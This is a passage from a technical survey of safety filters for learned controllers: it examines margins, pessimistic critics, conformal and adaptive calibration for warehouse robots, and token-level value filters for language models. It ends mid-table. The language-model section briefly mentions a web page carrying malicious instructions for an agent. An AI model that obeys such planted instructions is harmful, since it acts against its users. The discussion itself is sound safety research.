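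A filter would need this to hold for every action, but it does not. In the example, the estimate for slow driving is too low, and its threshold is above the real limit. Because the later steps of the run add a non-negative amount on average, no estimate in such a table can be too low by more than κ, apart from sampling error. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, so this bound is of little use for a failure probability.

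Dropping the term for recorded actions gives an upper bound for every action, as the last row of the table suggests. Kumar and colleagues prove this version too, again for a large enough weight. If the sampling error is small enough, it also keeps every estimate above its one-step target, which the advantage rule of Wagener and colleagues requires. However, it increases the average overestimate by κ at every step.

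Both versions measure mismatch rather than uncertainty. If fast driving makes up 10% of the records at a corner, the added amount is 0.04 whether there are two such records or 20,000. Hoeffding's radius would be 0.87 with two records and 0.009 with 20,000. Kumar and colleagues point out that the required weight falls as data accumulate, but a single weight for the whole state space must be large enough for the state with the fewest records.

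### The bound of Bharadhwaj and colleagues

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the pessimistic critic while the robot is learning. They derive a bound on the failure probability after each policy update, which combines the critic's overestimate with a limit on how much the policy may change. With their settings, a discount of 0.99 and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.01 between successive policies, the bound is

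failure probability ≤ d + e + 1,400A − 100Δ.

Here e is the error in the failure rate measured in the previous round of training. A is the largest change in expected risk, in any state, from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's. Δ is how much the critic overestimates, on average, the difference in risk between the two policies' actions.

The new policy stays within d if the overestimate Δ is larger than 14A + e/100. Nobody can calculate A before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the upper limit A ≤ 2, which requires an overestimate of more than 28. They also cap the critic's output at 1, which makes such an overestimate impossible. If A were 0.01, the required overestimate would be 0.14, which is possible but nearly three times the robot's limit. The design also keeps successive policies close, which reduces the mismatch that produces the overestimate the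 guarantee depends on.

The proof also assumes that every action the robot takes has passed the filter. Their filter uses the threshold

(1 − γ) × (d − failure rate in the previous round).

With the limit of 0.03 from their main experiments, the threshold is at most 0.0003. It is negative whenever more than 3% of the previous runs failed, and then no action can pass, because an estimated probability can't be below zero. The robot samples up to 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training. If the robot had to keep sampling until an action passed, a very pessimistic critic could stop it altogether.

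### The evidence for pessimistic critics

They tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and task rewards were similar or better. Failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A stricter limit led to fewer failures and slower learning, but some failures occurred even with a limit of zero, because the critic learns to predict failures only from examples of them.

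These results support the method as a whole more than the theory behind it. Weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 performed almost equally well, although the formula adds a hundred times as much to each estimate at 5 as at 0.05. The experiments did not compare the method with an ordinary critic with a lowered threshold, so they do not show which approach loses less reward for the same safety.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, separated the effect of the pessimistic penalty from the effect of choosing among several actions. In a simulated task where a car drives to a goal among hazards, their method had 109 constraint violations during training when the policy proposed one action at a time. Violations fell to 60 when the policy proposed ten actions and the car took the one with the lowest predicted cost. Adding the penalty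 reduced them to 20 and also improved the reward. This is good evidence that the penalty can help, but it is from one task, and they give no bound on the failure rate.

### When everything looks dangerous

The main objection to pessimistic critics is that they can make unfamiliar actions look as dangerous as harmful ones. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this harms training as well as filtering. Many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope of the predicted cost. If the predicted risk rises with speed, training slows the robot down, but if the critic predicts a risk of 0.9 at every speed, the slope is zero and doesn't show how to change the policy.

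Adding the same amount to every estimate would not change the slope, but the filter would reject more actions. The slope becomes less useful when the added amounts vary in ways unrelated to the danger, or when many estimates reach the cap. Lowering the threshold avoids this problem because it leaves the Q-function unchanged.

Bethell and colleagues compared predicted cost maps with the true ones in a driving task with 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found a related problem with rewards. In two simulated running tasks, conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random actions in the data increased.

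### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is meant to be pessimistic only where its estimates are uncertain. For each record, it computes

u = gᵀ(G + small constant × identity)⁻¹g,

where g lists how much the critic's output changes with each network weight, and G is the sum of ggᵀ over a batch of records. This is the expression under the root in the radius for linear features, with g in place of φ. The penalty is multiplied by log(1 + u), and this factor doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A refinement step then trains the critic on artificial examples, which give the most uncertain records the distance-weighted average cost of their nearest neighbours.

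In principle this fixes the weakness of the earlier penalty, because u is large where similar records are scarce. But their batches contain only 64 records, while the network has tens of thousands of weights. Evaluated exactly, the formula gives a u close to 1 for nearly every record in such a batch, so u would hardly differ between familiar and unfamiliar records. Their code may use an approximation that avoids this, since they report that prediction errors rise with the estimated uncertainty.

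The printed loss also has the wrong sign for a cost. Minimising it lowers the estimates for randomly chosen alternative actions and raises the estimate for the recorded action, as in conservative Q-learning for rewards. This would make unfamiliar actions look safer. Bethell and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text, so the formula may be a misprint.

The refinement step can introduce optimism even when it works as intended. If an uncertain record lies in the narrow strip beside the pillar and its confident neighbours are all in the open aisle, their average cost is low, so the step underestimates the hazard.

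Their theorem compares two ways of choosing the alternative actions and concludes that uniform sampling gives a larger penalty than sampling from the policy. This holds only if the difference in the main term exceeds the logarithm of the number of sampled actions. With 64 samples, the difference must exceed about 4.2 standard deviations of the critic's output. The theorem does not bound the failure probability or show that Q̂ is above Q.

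### Where the 40% comes from

The Uncertain Safety Critic's slope error was 0.10, 83% below the ordinary critic's. The headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations has weaker support. It comes from a task in which a car has to press the correct button. The Uncertain Safety Critic's average cost during training was 6.02, compared with 9.50 for an algorithm with no safety mechanism, but the conservative critic's was lower still, at 5.57. In the other three driving tasks, the Uncertain Safety Critic's cost was 3% to 7% below the conservative critic's. The difference was larger for a robot arm (18%) and for a running robot with a speed limit (93%).

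Bethell and colleagues also ran each trained policy ten times. The table gives the average cost in the driving tasks and the share of runs that completed the task.

| Task | Cost budget | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal, easier | 1 | 4.8 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) |
| Reach goal, harder | 5 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
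| Press button, easier | 5 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| Press button, harder | 5 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

The Uncertain Safety Critic was the only one of the three to complete every run, which supports the claim that it avoids paralysis. But its average cost was about three or four times the budget in three of the four tasks. The costs also varied a lot between runs, so ten runs are too few to rank the methods reliably.

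In the button tasks, the ordinary critic completed fewer runs than the conservative one and never pressed the right button in the harder version. This is further evidence that pessimism isn't what paralyses the car. A policy can stall for other reasons, such as a cost penalty that has grown too large during training. The Uncertain Safety Critic also took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

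### Choosing and combining the two

A lowered threshold is preferable when the engineers have a valid confidence radius that is small compared with the slack, because it comes with a proof and they can adjust it without retraining. A pessimistic critic makes more sense during exploration, when there is no valid radius yet and the alternative is an ordinary critic that underestimates unfamiliar risks. It can also help when a single margin would have to be larger than the slack, if the safest policy is well represented in the data and so receives little penalty. In both situations, the engineers should treat the pessimistic critic as a heuristic until they have tested it.

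Simply applying both corrections counts the same error twice. The moderate approach to the corner has an estimated risk of 0.03, so it passes a lowered threshold of 0.04. It also passes the original threshold of 0.05 if a pessimistic critic raises the estimate to 0.045. With both changes, the robot has to stop because 0.045 is above 0.04.

It is better to train the pessimistic critic first, freeze it, and then work out how far its estimates can still be too low. Suppose an ordinary critic estimates a risk of 0.03 for both the moderate and the fast approach, while separate tests show that the risk could be as high as 0.035 for the moderate approach and 0.08 for the fast one. A single margin must then be 0.05, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to zero, so the filter blocks both. If a pessimistic critic instead estimates 0.032 and 0.075, the margin is only 0.005 and the threshold is 0.045,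 so the filter allows the moderate approach and rejects the fast one.

If the critic had added 0.02 to both estimates, the required margin would have shrunk by 0.02, and the filter would still have blocked both actions. Adding the same amount to every estimate therefore makes no difference after calibration. A pessimistic critic reduces the number of blocked actions only if it adds more to the estimates that are more likely to be too low.

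## Does the guarantee survive when the policy or the environment changes?

The bounds on the estimation error apply to one policy in one environment. Installing the filter changes the policy, and so does every later adjustment of the threshold. The environment, here the warehouse, can change too.

### How a new threshold changes the policy

Suppose the robot runs with a threshold of 0.05 and usually takes the main aisle, where the corner has an estimated risk of 0.045. Tests show that Q̂ can be 0.01 too low, so the engineers lower the threshold to 0.04. The filter now blocks the corner, and the robot takes a side aisle. But the 0.01 figure came from runs in the main aisle, so it is no evidence of how large the error is in the side aisle, which hardly appears in the data.

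If Q describes the robot's behaviour with the filter on, the new threshold also changes Q. The risk of entering the main aisle used to include the risk of driving around the corner. Now the robot stops before the corner and turns back, so the risk of entering the aisle includes the risk of turning around in traffic. The old Q̂ describes a policy the robot no longer follows.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) encountered the first of these problems in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. They learned a safety value function from runs of an unfiltered policy and found errors in it when the filtered policy reached states outside those runs.

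Adjusting the threshold repeatedly may not settle on one value. Suppose tests in the side aisle show an error of at most 0.003. The rule d − ε then gives a threshold of 0.047, which lets the robot back into the main aisle, where the error is 0.01 and the threshold has to return to 0.04. The engineers can avoid this cycle by keeping the threshold at 0.04. A threshold is low enough if it is below d by at least the error measured while it is in use. A threshold of 0.04 is 0.01 below d, and the error measured with it is only 0.003.

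### Breaking the loop

If the engineers define Q for a fixed fallback policy, changing the threshold or the task policy does not alter Q. If ε is also a uniform bound, it covers states that the robot has never visited, so the tightened threshold stays valid after any number of these changes. The engineers still have to limit the total risk of a run, for example with the advantage rule of Wagener and colleagues. But if ε only bounds the average error over the visited states, fixing Q is not enough, because a new policy visits those states in different proportions.

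Alternatively, the engineers can test every new version on fresh runs. With ten releases, each tested independently at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one wrong result can reach 40%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the engineers can apply the union bound and divide δ = 0.05 by ten. Each release then needs 104 test deliveries without a collision, instead of 59, to show that the collision risk is at most 0.05.

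If the engineers don't know how many releases there will be, they can give the k-th release a share of δ/(k(k+1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ. The tenth release then needs 151 clean deliveries and the hundredth needs 239, so the requirement grows slowly even with frequent updates. The runs have to be new, not those on which the engineers chose the threshold. They should also take place in a simulator or an empty test hall, because nobody has yet shown the new policy to be safe.

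### Learning with a margin that shrinks

A robot that learns while it works may change its policy after every delivery, which leaves no time to run a hundred tests between changes. Its margin has to be calculated from the data collected so far, so the margin starts wide and shrinks as data accumulates.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that tightening the threshold before each episode can keep every episode within the limit. They assume that next-state probabilities are linear in a known list of features. Their algorithm adds a confidence radius to a policy's estimated cost and requires the sum to stay within the limit. (They state the constraint as a minimum utility, so their signs are reversed.) It also adds a radius to the estimated reward, which draws the robot towards unfamiliar places and so shrinks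 the radii.

At first the radii may be so large that no policy passes, so the algorithm needs a policy that the engineers already know is safe, such as a slow, rule-based driver. In the simplified one-step version, it uses this policy until the radius of the policy's cost is at most half the slack, because the estimate can be one radius too high before the algorithm adds another. The filter of He and colleagues double counts in the same way. With a slack of 0.04, the radius has to fall to 0.02, which would take about 3,700 deliveries if the engineers counted collisions and used Hoeffding's radius at 95% confidence.

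From then on, a policy better than the safe one can pass. Suppose the radius is 0.01 for the safe policy and 0.05 for the best one. A mixture that uses the best policy a sixth of the time has a true cost of d − 0.033, and twice its average radius is also 0.033, so it just passes. As the radii shrink, the share of the best policy can grow. The proof uses this mixture only to show that an acceptable policy exists, and the algorithm never computes it.

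In the full version, the robot chooses actions at random, favoring those with a high optimistic reward and a high pessimistic safety value. A weight λ sets the importance of safety. The algorithm searches for a small λ that satisfies the pessimistic constraint and returns to the known safe policy if even the largest λ fails.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm uses across all K episodes meets the limit. The total reward lost grows roughly with √K, and the number of episodes that need the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K. Covering all episodes with a single δ also requires only a modest increase in the radius. In the one-step version, the main part of the radius grows with √ln(4K/δ), so it roughly doubles when the guarantee covers a million rounds instead of one.

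The limit applies to the expected cost of each policy, so a single delivery can still end in a collision. The bound on the number of episodes with the safe policy is also far larger than the number of deliveries any warehouse will make. It is proportional to (features)³ × (steps)⁴/slack², which is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for ten features, 400 steps and a slack of 0.04.

### Learning without a known safe policy

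*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) does not require a known safe policy, but it bounds only the total violation over all episodes and does not guarantee that every episode is safe. Only episodes over the limit count toward this total. If the limit is 0.05, a delivery with a risk of 0.09 adds 0.04 to the total, even if safer deliveries bring the average risk down to 0.05.

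Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the constraint in episode t by a margin proportional to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. Once the margin is smaller than half the slack, the violation in an episode is at most

learning error + bias − margin,

or zero if this is negative. The bias comes from extra terms that stop the policy from oscillating around the limit. The bounds on both errors shrink no more slowly than t^(−1/6), again apart from logarithms. A large enough margin that shrinks at this rate therefore keeps the total violation almost constant, however long the robot keeps learning. A margin that shrank faster could fall below the error and let violations accumulate.

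The drawback is that the margin shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes 64 times as many episodes, and reducing it to a tenth takes a million times as many. The bound on total lost reward grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes, whereas it grows as √T for some methods that allow more violations.

A near-constant bound can also be large. Early on, the margin can exceed the slack, so no policy qualifies, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in each of these episodes. The number of such episodes does not depend on T, but it grows steeply with the size of the problem. Violations can therefore be concentrated early, when the robot has the least data. The algorithm also needs the slack as an input to cap the penalty for violations.

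Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps. It kept violations near zero, while two comparison methods oscillated and accumulated more violations. But the researchers multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because it was too conservative, and the proof does not cover a margin that small. Removing the stabilising terms brought the oscillations back, so the experiment is better evidence for those terms than for the size of the margin.

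*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, and obtains both kinds of guarantee. If the engineers know a strictly safe policy and its costs, then with high probability every policy the main algorithms execute stays within the limits. An extension keeps this guarantee when the engineers know the policy but have to estimate its costs. If they know only that such a policy exists, the algorithm must first find one, and the total violation is at most a constant.

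| Result | Known in advance | Violations, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kitamura and colleagues | a safe policy and its slack | none in any episode |
| Li, Shu and colleagues, main version | a safe policy and its costs | none in any episode |
| Li, Shu and colleagues, costs estimated | a safe policy | none in any episode |
| Li, Shu and colleagues, policy and costs unknown | that a safe policy exists | constant total |
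| Zuo and colleagues | the slack | near-constant total |

The difference is unavoidable in general. If the engineers know nothing about which policies are safe, the first policy they deliver is a guess, and no margin can guarantee that it is safe.

### When the mix of situations changes

These learning results assume that the environment stays the same. The simplest change after deployment is in how often familiar situations occur. Suppose the engineers calibrated the predicted clearance on 1,000 deliveries, 900 in quiet hours and 100 in busy hours. The network overestimated the clearance by less than 10 cm in the quiet hours and by 10 to 30 cm, evenly spread, in the busy ones. Ordinary conformal calibration at 95% gives an offset of about 20 cm. If half the deliveries later take place in busy hours, the error will exceed 20 cm in a quarter of all deliveries.

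Weighted calibration corrects this by giving each old delivery a weight equal to the density ratio, the share of such deliveries now divided by their share in the calibration data. A busy delivery gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a quiet one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The engineers then rank the errors as before but add up weights instead of counting deliveries. The new delivery also gets a weight, and they treat its error as infinitely large because they don't know it yet. The offset is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total.

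For a new busy delivery, the total weight is 500 + 500 + 5 = 1,005, and the offset has to cover 95% of that, or 954.75. The quiet deliveries provide 500, and the remaining 454.75 requires 91 of the busy ones, which puts the offset at about 28 cm. With the correct ratios, the error stays below the offset in at least 95% of new deliveries, averaged over calibration sets. But the weights make the result noisier. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², they reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 deliveries to about 360.

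If the engineers have to estimate the ratio, the guarantee weakens. In the example, if 70% of the new deliveries turn out to be in busy hours instead of 50%, the error will exceed 28 cm in about 6% of deliveries. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) shows the difference between knowing and estimating for one-off decisions about whether to treat a person. Its method limits the probability that the rule treats someone whom the treatment would harm. In a randomised experiment, the researchers know each person's chance of receiving the treatment, so the limit holds exactly for any sample size. With ordinary records, they have to estimate these chances, so the probability can exceed the limit. The excess disappears as the data grow only if they consistently estimate either the treatment chances or the outcomes.

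Like ordinary records, a robot's logs generally don't include action probabilities unless software chose the actions and recorded the probabilities. The ratio for a complete run is the product of the ratios at each step, so small errors in those ratios can grow into a large error over 400 steps.

Weighting cannot correct for a change in what happens within a situation. If the forklifts now drive faster, the old deliveries from busy hours no longer show how large the errors are in those hours, whatever weight they get. Weighting also fails for situations that never occurred in the calibration data, because there are no deliveries to weight.

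### A margin that reacts to errors

Adaptive conformal inference does not need the density ratio. It widens the margin after a bad prediction and narrows it after good ones. Huriot and colleagues use it in a safety filter called Adaptive Conformal Filtering. Their Q is a safety margin value, so higher is safer. The filter works with a numerical summary of camera images.

After each step, the filter compares its prediction Q̂(s,a) with the target

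R = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), V̂(s′)},

where h is the current clearance and V̂(s′) is the learned value of the next state. This is the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues. The score is max{Q̂(s,a) − R, 0}, the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic.

The margin q is a quantile of all past scores. The filter keeps a working error rate αₜ and chooses q so that a share of about 1 − αₜ of the past scores do not exceed it. If the next score is above q, the step counts as an error and errₜ = 1. Otherwise errₜ = 0. The update is

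αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate and λ is now a learning rate. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.045, and a step without an error raises it by 0.005. If αₜ falls to about zero, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over. If αₜ rises above 1, q is zero.

The filter allows the task policy's action if

Q̂(s,a) ≥ q + γv + (1 − γ)h(s),

where v is the lowest acceptable value for the next state. To see why, suppose the step is not an error, so R ≥ Q̂(s,a) − q. Since R is also at most (1 − γ)h(s) + γV̂(s′), it follows that V̂(s′) ≥ v. With γ = 0.98, v = 0.1, h = 2 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.098 + 0.04, or about 0.64. A fixed filter would use 0.1 throughout.

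### What the theorem guarantees

Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ)/(λT),

where the last α is the working rate after the final step. The general theory keeps this rate between −λ and 1 + λ. With 1,000 steps, λ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.1, the numerator is at most 0.95 in size, so the realised error rate is within 0.95/50 = 0.019 of its target. For a single delivery of 400 steps, the figure is 0.048. The result needs no exchangeability and no assumption about how the environment changes.

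This filter guarantees only the upper limit on the error rate. The scores are never negative, so a calm period can pass without an error even when q is zero, and αₜ then keeps rising past 1. The upper limit is tighter than the one in the theorem. In the same example, the error rate can exceed its target by at most 0.15/50 = 0.003.

But the filter can be slow to react after many steps without an optimistic prediction. After 1,000 such steps, αₜ is 5.1. If the environment then changes so that every prediction is too optimistic, more than a hundred errors will occur before the margin rises above zero. The update rule as printed does not cap αₜ, but capping it at 1 would reduce the delay to about 22 errors without weakening the upper limit.

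The theorem compares one learned value with another, so it does not limit how often the robot fails. If the learned value is one metre too high everywhere, the prediction and the target are both too high, and with γ = 0.98 the score is typically only 2 cm. If the network does not recognise forklifts, its predictions can match their targets perfectly until the robot hits one. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee. They assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany real changes in safety, and they do not certify the fallback policy.

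The error rate is also averaged over all steps, including those under the fallback policy. If the fallback controls 42% of the steps and makes no errors, a 20% error rate over all steps means a rate of nearly 35% on the task policy's steps. The theorem therefore does not imply the paper's claim that, in the long run, at least a fraction 1 − α of the task policy's steps will satisfy the constraint.

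### The two driving tests

Huriot and colleagues first simulated a car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. During training, its speed was constant and its steering exact. In three of the four tests, they disturbed the speed, the steering or both at every step, by up to 100% of the normal speed and of the largest steering command. The target error rate was 0.2. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value was 0.1 or less.

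| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Fallback steps, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 / 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 / 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 / 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

The car reached all its goals in every run. The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps, but it also used the fallback more often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well. Huriot and colleagues chose the fixed threshold to balance safety and reaching the goal, and they do not show results for stricter ones.

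In the second, more informative test, a car with two driven wheels had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, it averaged 287 unsafe steps per run without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 36 with the adaptive filter at a target of 0.2. The two filters used the fallback about equally often, on 435 and 424 steps, and the car reached about the same number of goals with each, 1.16 and 1.20. The adaptive filter therefore did better by intervening at different moments. With a target of 0.1, unsafe steps fell to 20, but the car reached only 0.80 goals.

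The car reached fewer goals with either filter than the 5.92 it reached without one. Unsafe steps are again those with a low learned value, so counting them does not measure how many collisions the filters prevented.

### Tightening before the change

An adaptive filter has to make errors before it becomes more cautious. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to tighten the threshold in advance. A network summarises recent traffic as a list of numbers, and a second network forecasts that list a few steps ahead. The distance A between the two lists measures the expected change. From past runs, Tomashevskiy sets a capacity C, a size of change after which the agent usually recovered its safety in time. The threshold is then

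d − λ max(0, A/C − 1),

where λ sets the strength of the tightening. With d = 0.05, λ = 0.02 and a forecast change of 1.5 times the capacity, the threshold falls to 0.04. Familiar changes leave it alone.

In a simulation of merging into motorway traffic, violations occurred on 6.9% of steps in the 1,000 steps after a change of traffic conditions. The tightened filter alone reduced this to 5.1%, and adding a training penalty for risky actions during such changes reduced it to 4.4%. But the conditions changed on about half of all steps, so each 1,000-step window contained roughly 500 further changes. Without the method, the violation rate 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change was 7.0%, nearly the same as in the first 1,000. The test therefore provides little evidence about recovery from a single change. It also lacks a comparison with a threshold that is always lower and a full report of how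 well the car performed its task.

The accompanying theory depends on the cost estimates ranking actions correctly up to a bounded error. Those estimates are least reliable in a new kind of traffic, and the network that makes the forecast has the same limitation.

### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

A robot cannot always learn from an error in time to prevent a failure. If it pulls the wrong block out of a tower, the tower may fall before the robot can widen its safety margin. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy) therefore treats unfamiliar situations themselves as failures.

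Their filter relies on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In one example, the training data never show a car entering a certain dangerous area, so the model wrongly predicts that a car entering it will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A value function learned from such predictions will rate the area as safe.

To detect unfamiliar situations, several networks learn to predict the next state, and the method measures how much their predictions disagree. The measure subtracts the randomness that each network predicts, because a familiar situation can also be hard to predict. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the situation counts as a failure, just like a collision. The safety value then accounts for these situations several steps ahead, and the fallback policy learns to avoid them.

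Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on complete held-out runs. For example, they can score each run by the 95th percentile of disagreement across its steps, then use the 95th smallest score from 99 runs as the threshold. With probability at least 95%, a new run of the same kind will have at most 5% of its steps flagged as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not ensure correct predictions in familiar situations.

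The calibration still worked well in a simulated driving test where the training data contained no failures. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the disagreement threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

They also simulated a robot arm that has to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

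| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, without subtracting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Huriot and colleagues object that this approach can be too conservative because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places even when they are harmless. The results partly support this objection, since the filter intervened five times as often as the one for known failures and left more attempts unfinished. But it also had the highest success rate, so the extra caution was worthwhile in this task. The last row shows that the caution can easily become excessive if the filter treats randomness as unfamiliarity.

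Avoiding unfamiliar states also weakens the loop between threshold and policy, because it keeps the robot near states covered by its data. But the robot also collects no data about new ones. If the warehouse opens a wider and safer aisle, the filter may reject it indefinitely unless the engineers drive the robot through it themselves and retrain the model on the recordings.

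## Can the method protect language models?

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A safety filter can check each token before the model adds it to the text, just as the robot's filter checks each steering command. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token or a call to an outside tool, and the policy is the model's probabilities for the next token.

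For language models, harm is usually judged on the finished response. Let V be the probability that a partial response ends up safe if the model continues writing as usual. V replaces Q(s,a) and is computed on the text with a candidate token added, but higher values of V are safer. A limit of d = 0.05 on the probability of harm therefore becomes a minimum of c = 0.95 on V, and raising this threshold makes the method more cautious.

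### A filter on tokens

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for chat models in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. It rejects every token that would bring V below c, and the model samples from the rest in proportion to their usual probabilities. Suppose the model would start its answer with "Certainly" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Well" 10%, and the values of V after these words are 0.40, 0.99 and 0.96. At c = 0.95 the filter rejects "Certainly", and the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Well" rise to 75% and 25%.

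If V is exact, the filter guarantees a minimum chance of finishing safely. The V of any text is the average of V over the possible next tokens, here 0.63. Removing the tokens below the threshold raises this average, here to 0.98. Repeating this argument backwards from the end of the response shows that the filtered model is at least as likely to finish safely as the unfiltered one. Every accepted token has V ≥ c, so the filtered model's chance of finishing safely is at least c after each one.

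The average also ensures that the filter is recursively feasible. If V is at least c now, it can't be below c after every possible next token, so at least one token passes. This guarantee can fail only at the first token, because V may already be below c for the prompt alone.

The exact filter does far better than its floor. Once a response is complete, its V is either 1 or 0, so any threshold above zero blocks the last token of an unsafe response, and the exact filter never completes one. The robot that passed twenty correct checks still had a 64% risk of collision because chance acted after each check. In plain text, the only chance event is the choice of the token, and the filter checks the token after the model has chosen it. With tool calls, chance can again act after the check. For example, a web page may turn out to contain malicious instructions after the filter has approved the request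 to open it. The floor of c still holds if the agent takes the safest available action whenever no action passes the check, but the filter can no longer rule out an unsafe outcome.

### The threshold for a learned value

In practice, the filter needs an estimate V̂. Einbinder and colleagues train a small network that reads the language model's internal activations and predicts whether a judge will call the finished response safe. If its error is at most η for every text, then V ≥ V̂ − η, so the filter has to require

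V̂ ≥ c + η

to keep V at or above c. With c = 0.95 and η = 0.02, the threshold is 0.97.

With the tightened threshold of c + η = 0.97, the filter can reject every possible next token. Suppose it has accepted a text with V̂ = 0.97 and a true V of 0.95. If V stays at 0.95 whatever the next token is, the estimates can be as low as 0.93, and no token passes. A token is certain to pass only if its true V is at least c + 2η = 0.99. The error counts twice, as it did for He and colleagues' pendulum, because it raises the threshold and can also lower the estimate. If η is above 0.05, the threshold exceeds 1 and the filter rejects everything.

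Einbinder and colleagues report an average gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. The largest error must be at least about that big, so if the errors made V̂ too high, no token could pass at c = 0.95. The errors may be mostly harmless, because the training gave extra weight to unsafe responses, which tends to lower V̂, but Einbinder and colleagues don't report their direction.

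A uniform bound is also a strong assumption for text. The true V of a finished response is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so an η below one half would require the network's prediction to be below one half for every finished unsafe response. The network's average prediction over the last quarter of the response was above one half for 24% to 41% of unsafe responses, depending on the data set. A small η that holds for every text is therefore not realistic for this network.

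### A guarantee against needless interventions

The guarantee that Einbinder and colleagues do give concerns the opposite error, interrupting a response that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the unfiltered model writes 1,000 responses to a prompt, of which 840 are safe, and c = 0.5. Whenever V first drops below 0.5, the response is more likely to end up unsafe than safe. On average, the filter therefore interrupts fewer safe responses than unsafe ones, and there are only 160 unsafe ones. So it interrupts at most 160 of the 840 safe responses, or 19%. In general,

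share of safe responses interrupted ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the unfiltered model's probability of a safe response. For many prompts, the last factor is an average over the safe responses. At c = 0.95 and p = 0.84, the bound is 3.6, which is no information at all. With p = 0.99, it is again 19%.

This too requires the exact V. For a learned V̂, they use conformal calibration. They take held-out safe responses, record the lowest V̂ each one reaches, and set the threshold so that few of these minima lie below it. With 860 safe responses and an allowed interruption rate of α = 5%, the threshold is the 43rd lowest minimum. The filter then interrupts a new safe response with probability at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets, however inaccurate V̂ is.

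This guarantee does not limit unsafe outputs, because the calibration set contains no unsafe responses that could influence the threshold. The guarantee would hold even if V̂ were a random number, but the filter would then miss about 95% of unsafe responses. Engineers could instead calibrate on unsafe responses, as Feldman and colleagues did with crashes, to limit how often the filter misses them. But after the filter rejects a token, the model writes a new continuation, which can also be unsafe.

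The experiments suggest that this happens often. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations on which the unfiltered model's responses were harmless 84% of the time. The filter drew up to 40 candidates for each token, and if none passed, it used the one with the highest V̂.

| Allowed rate α | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
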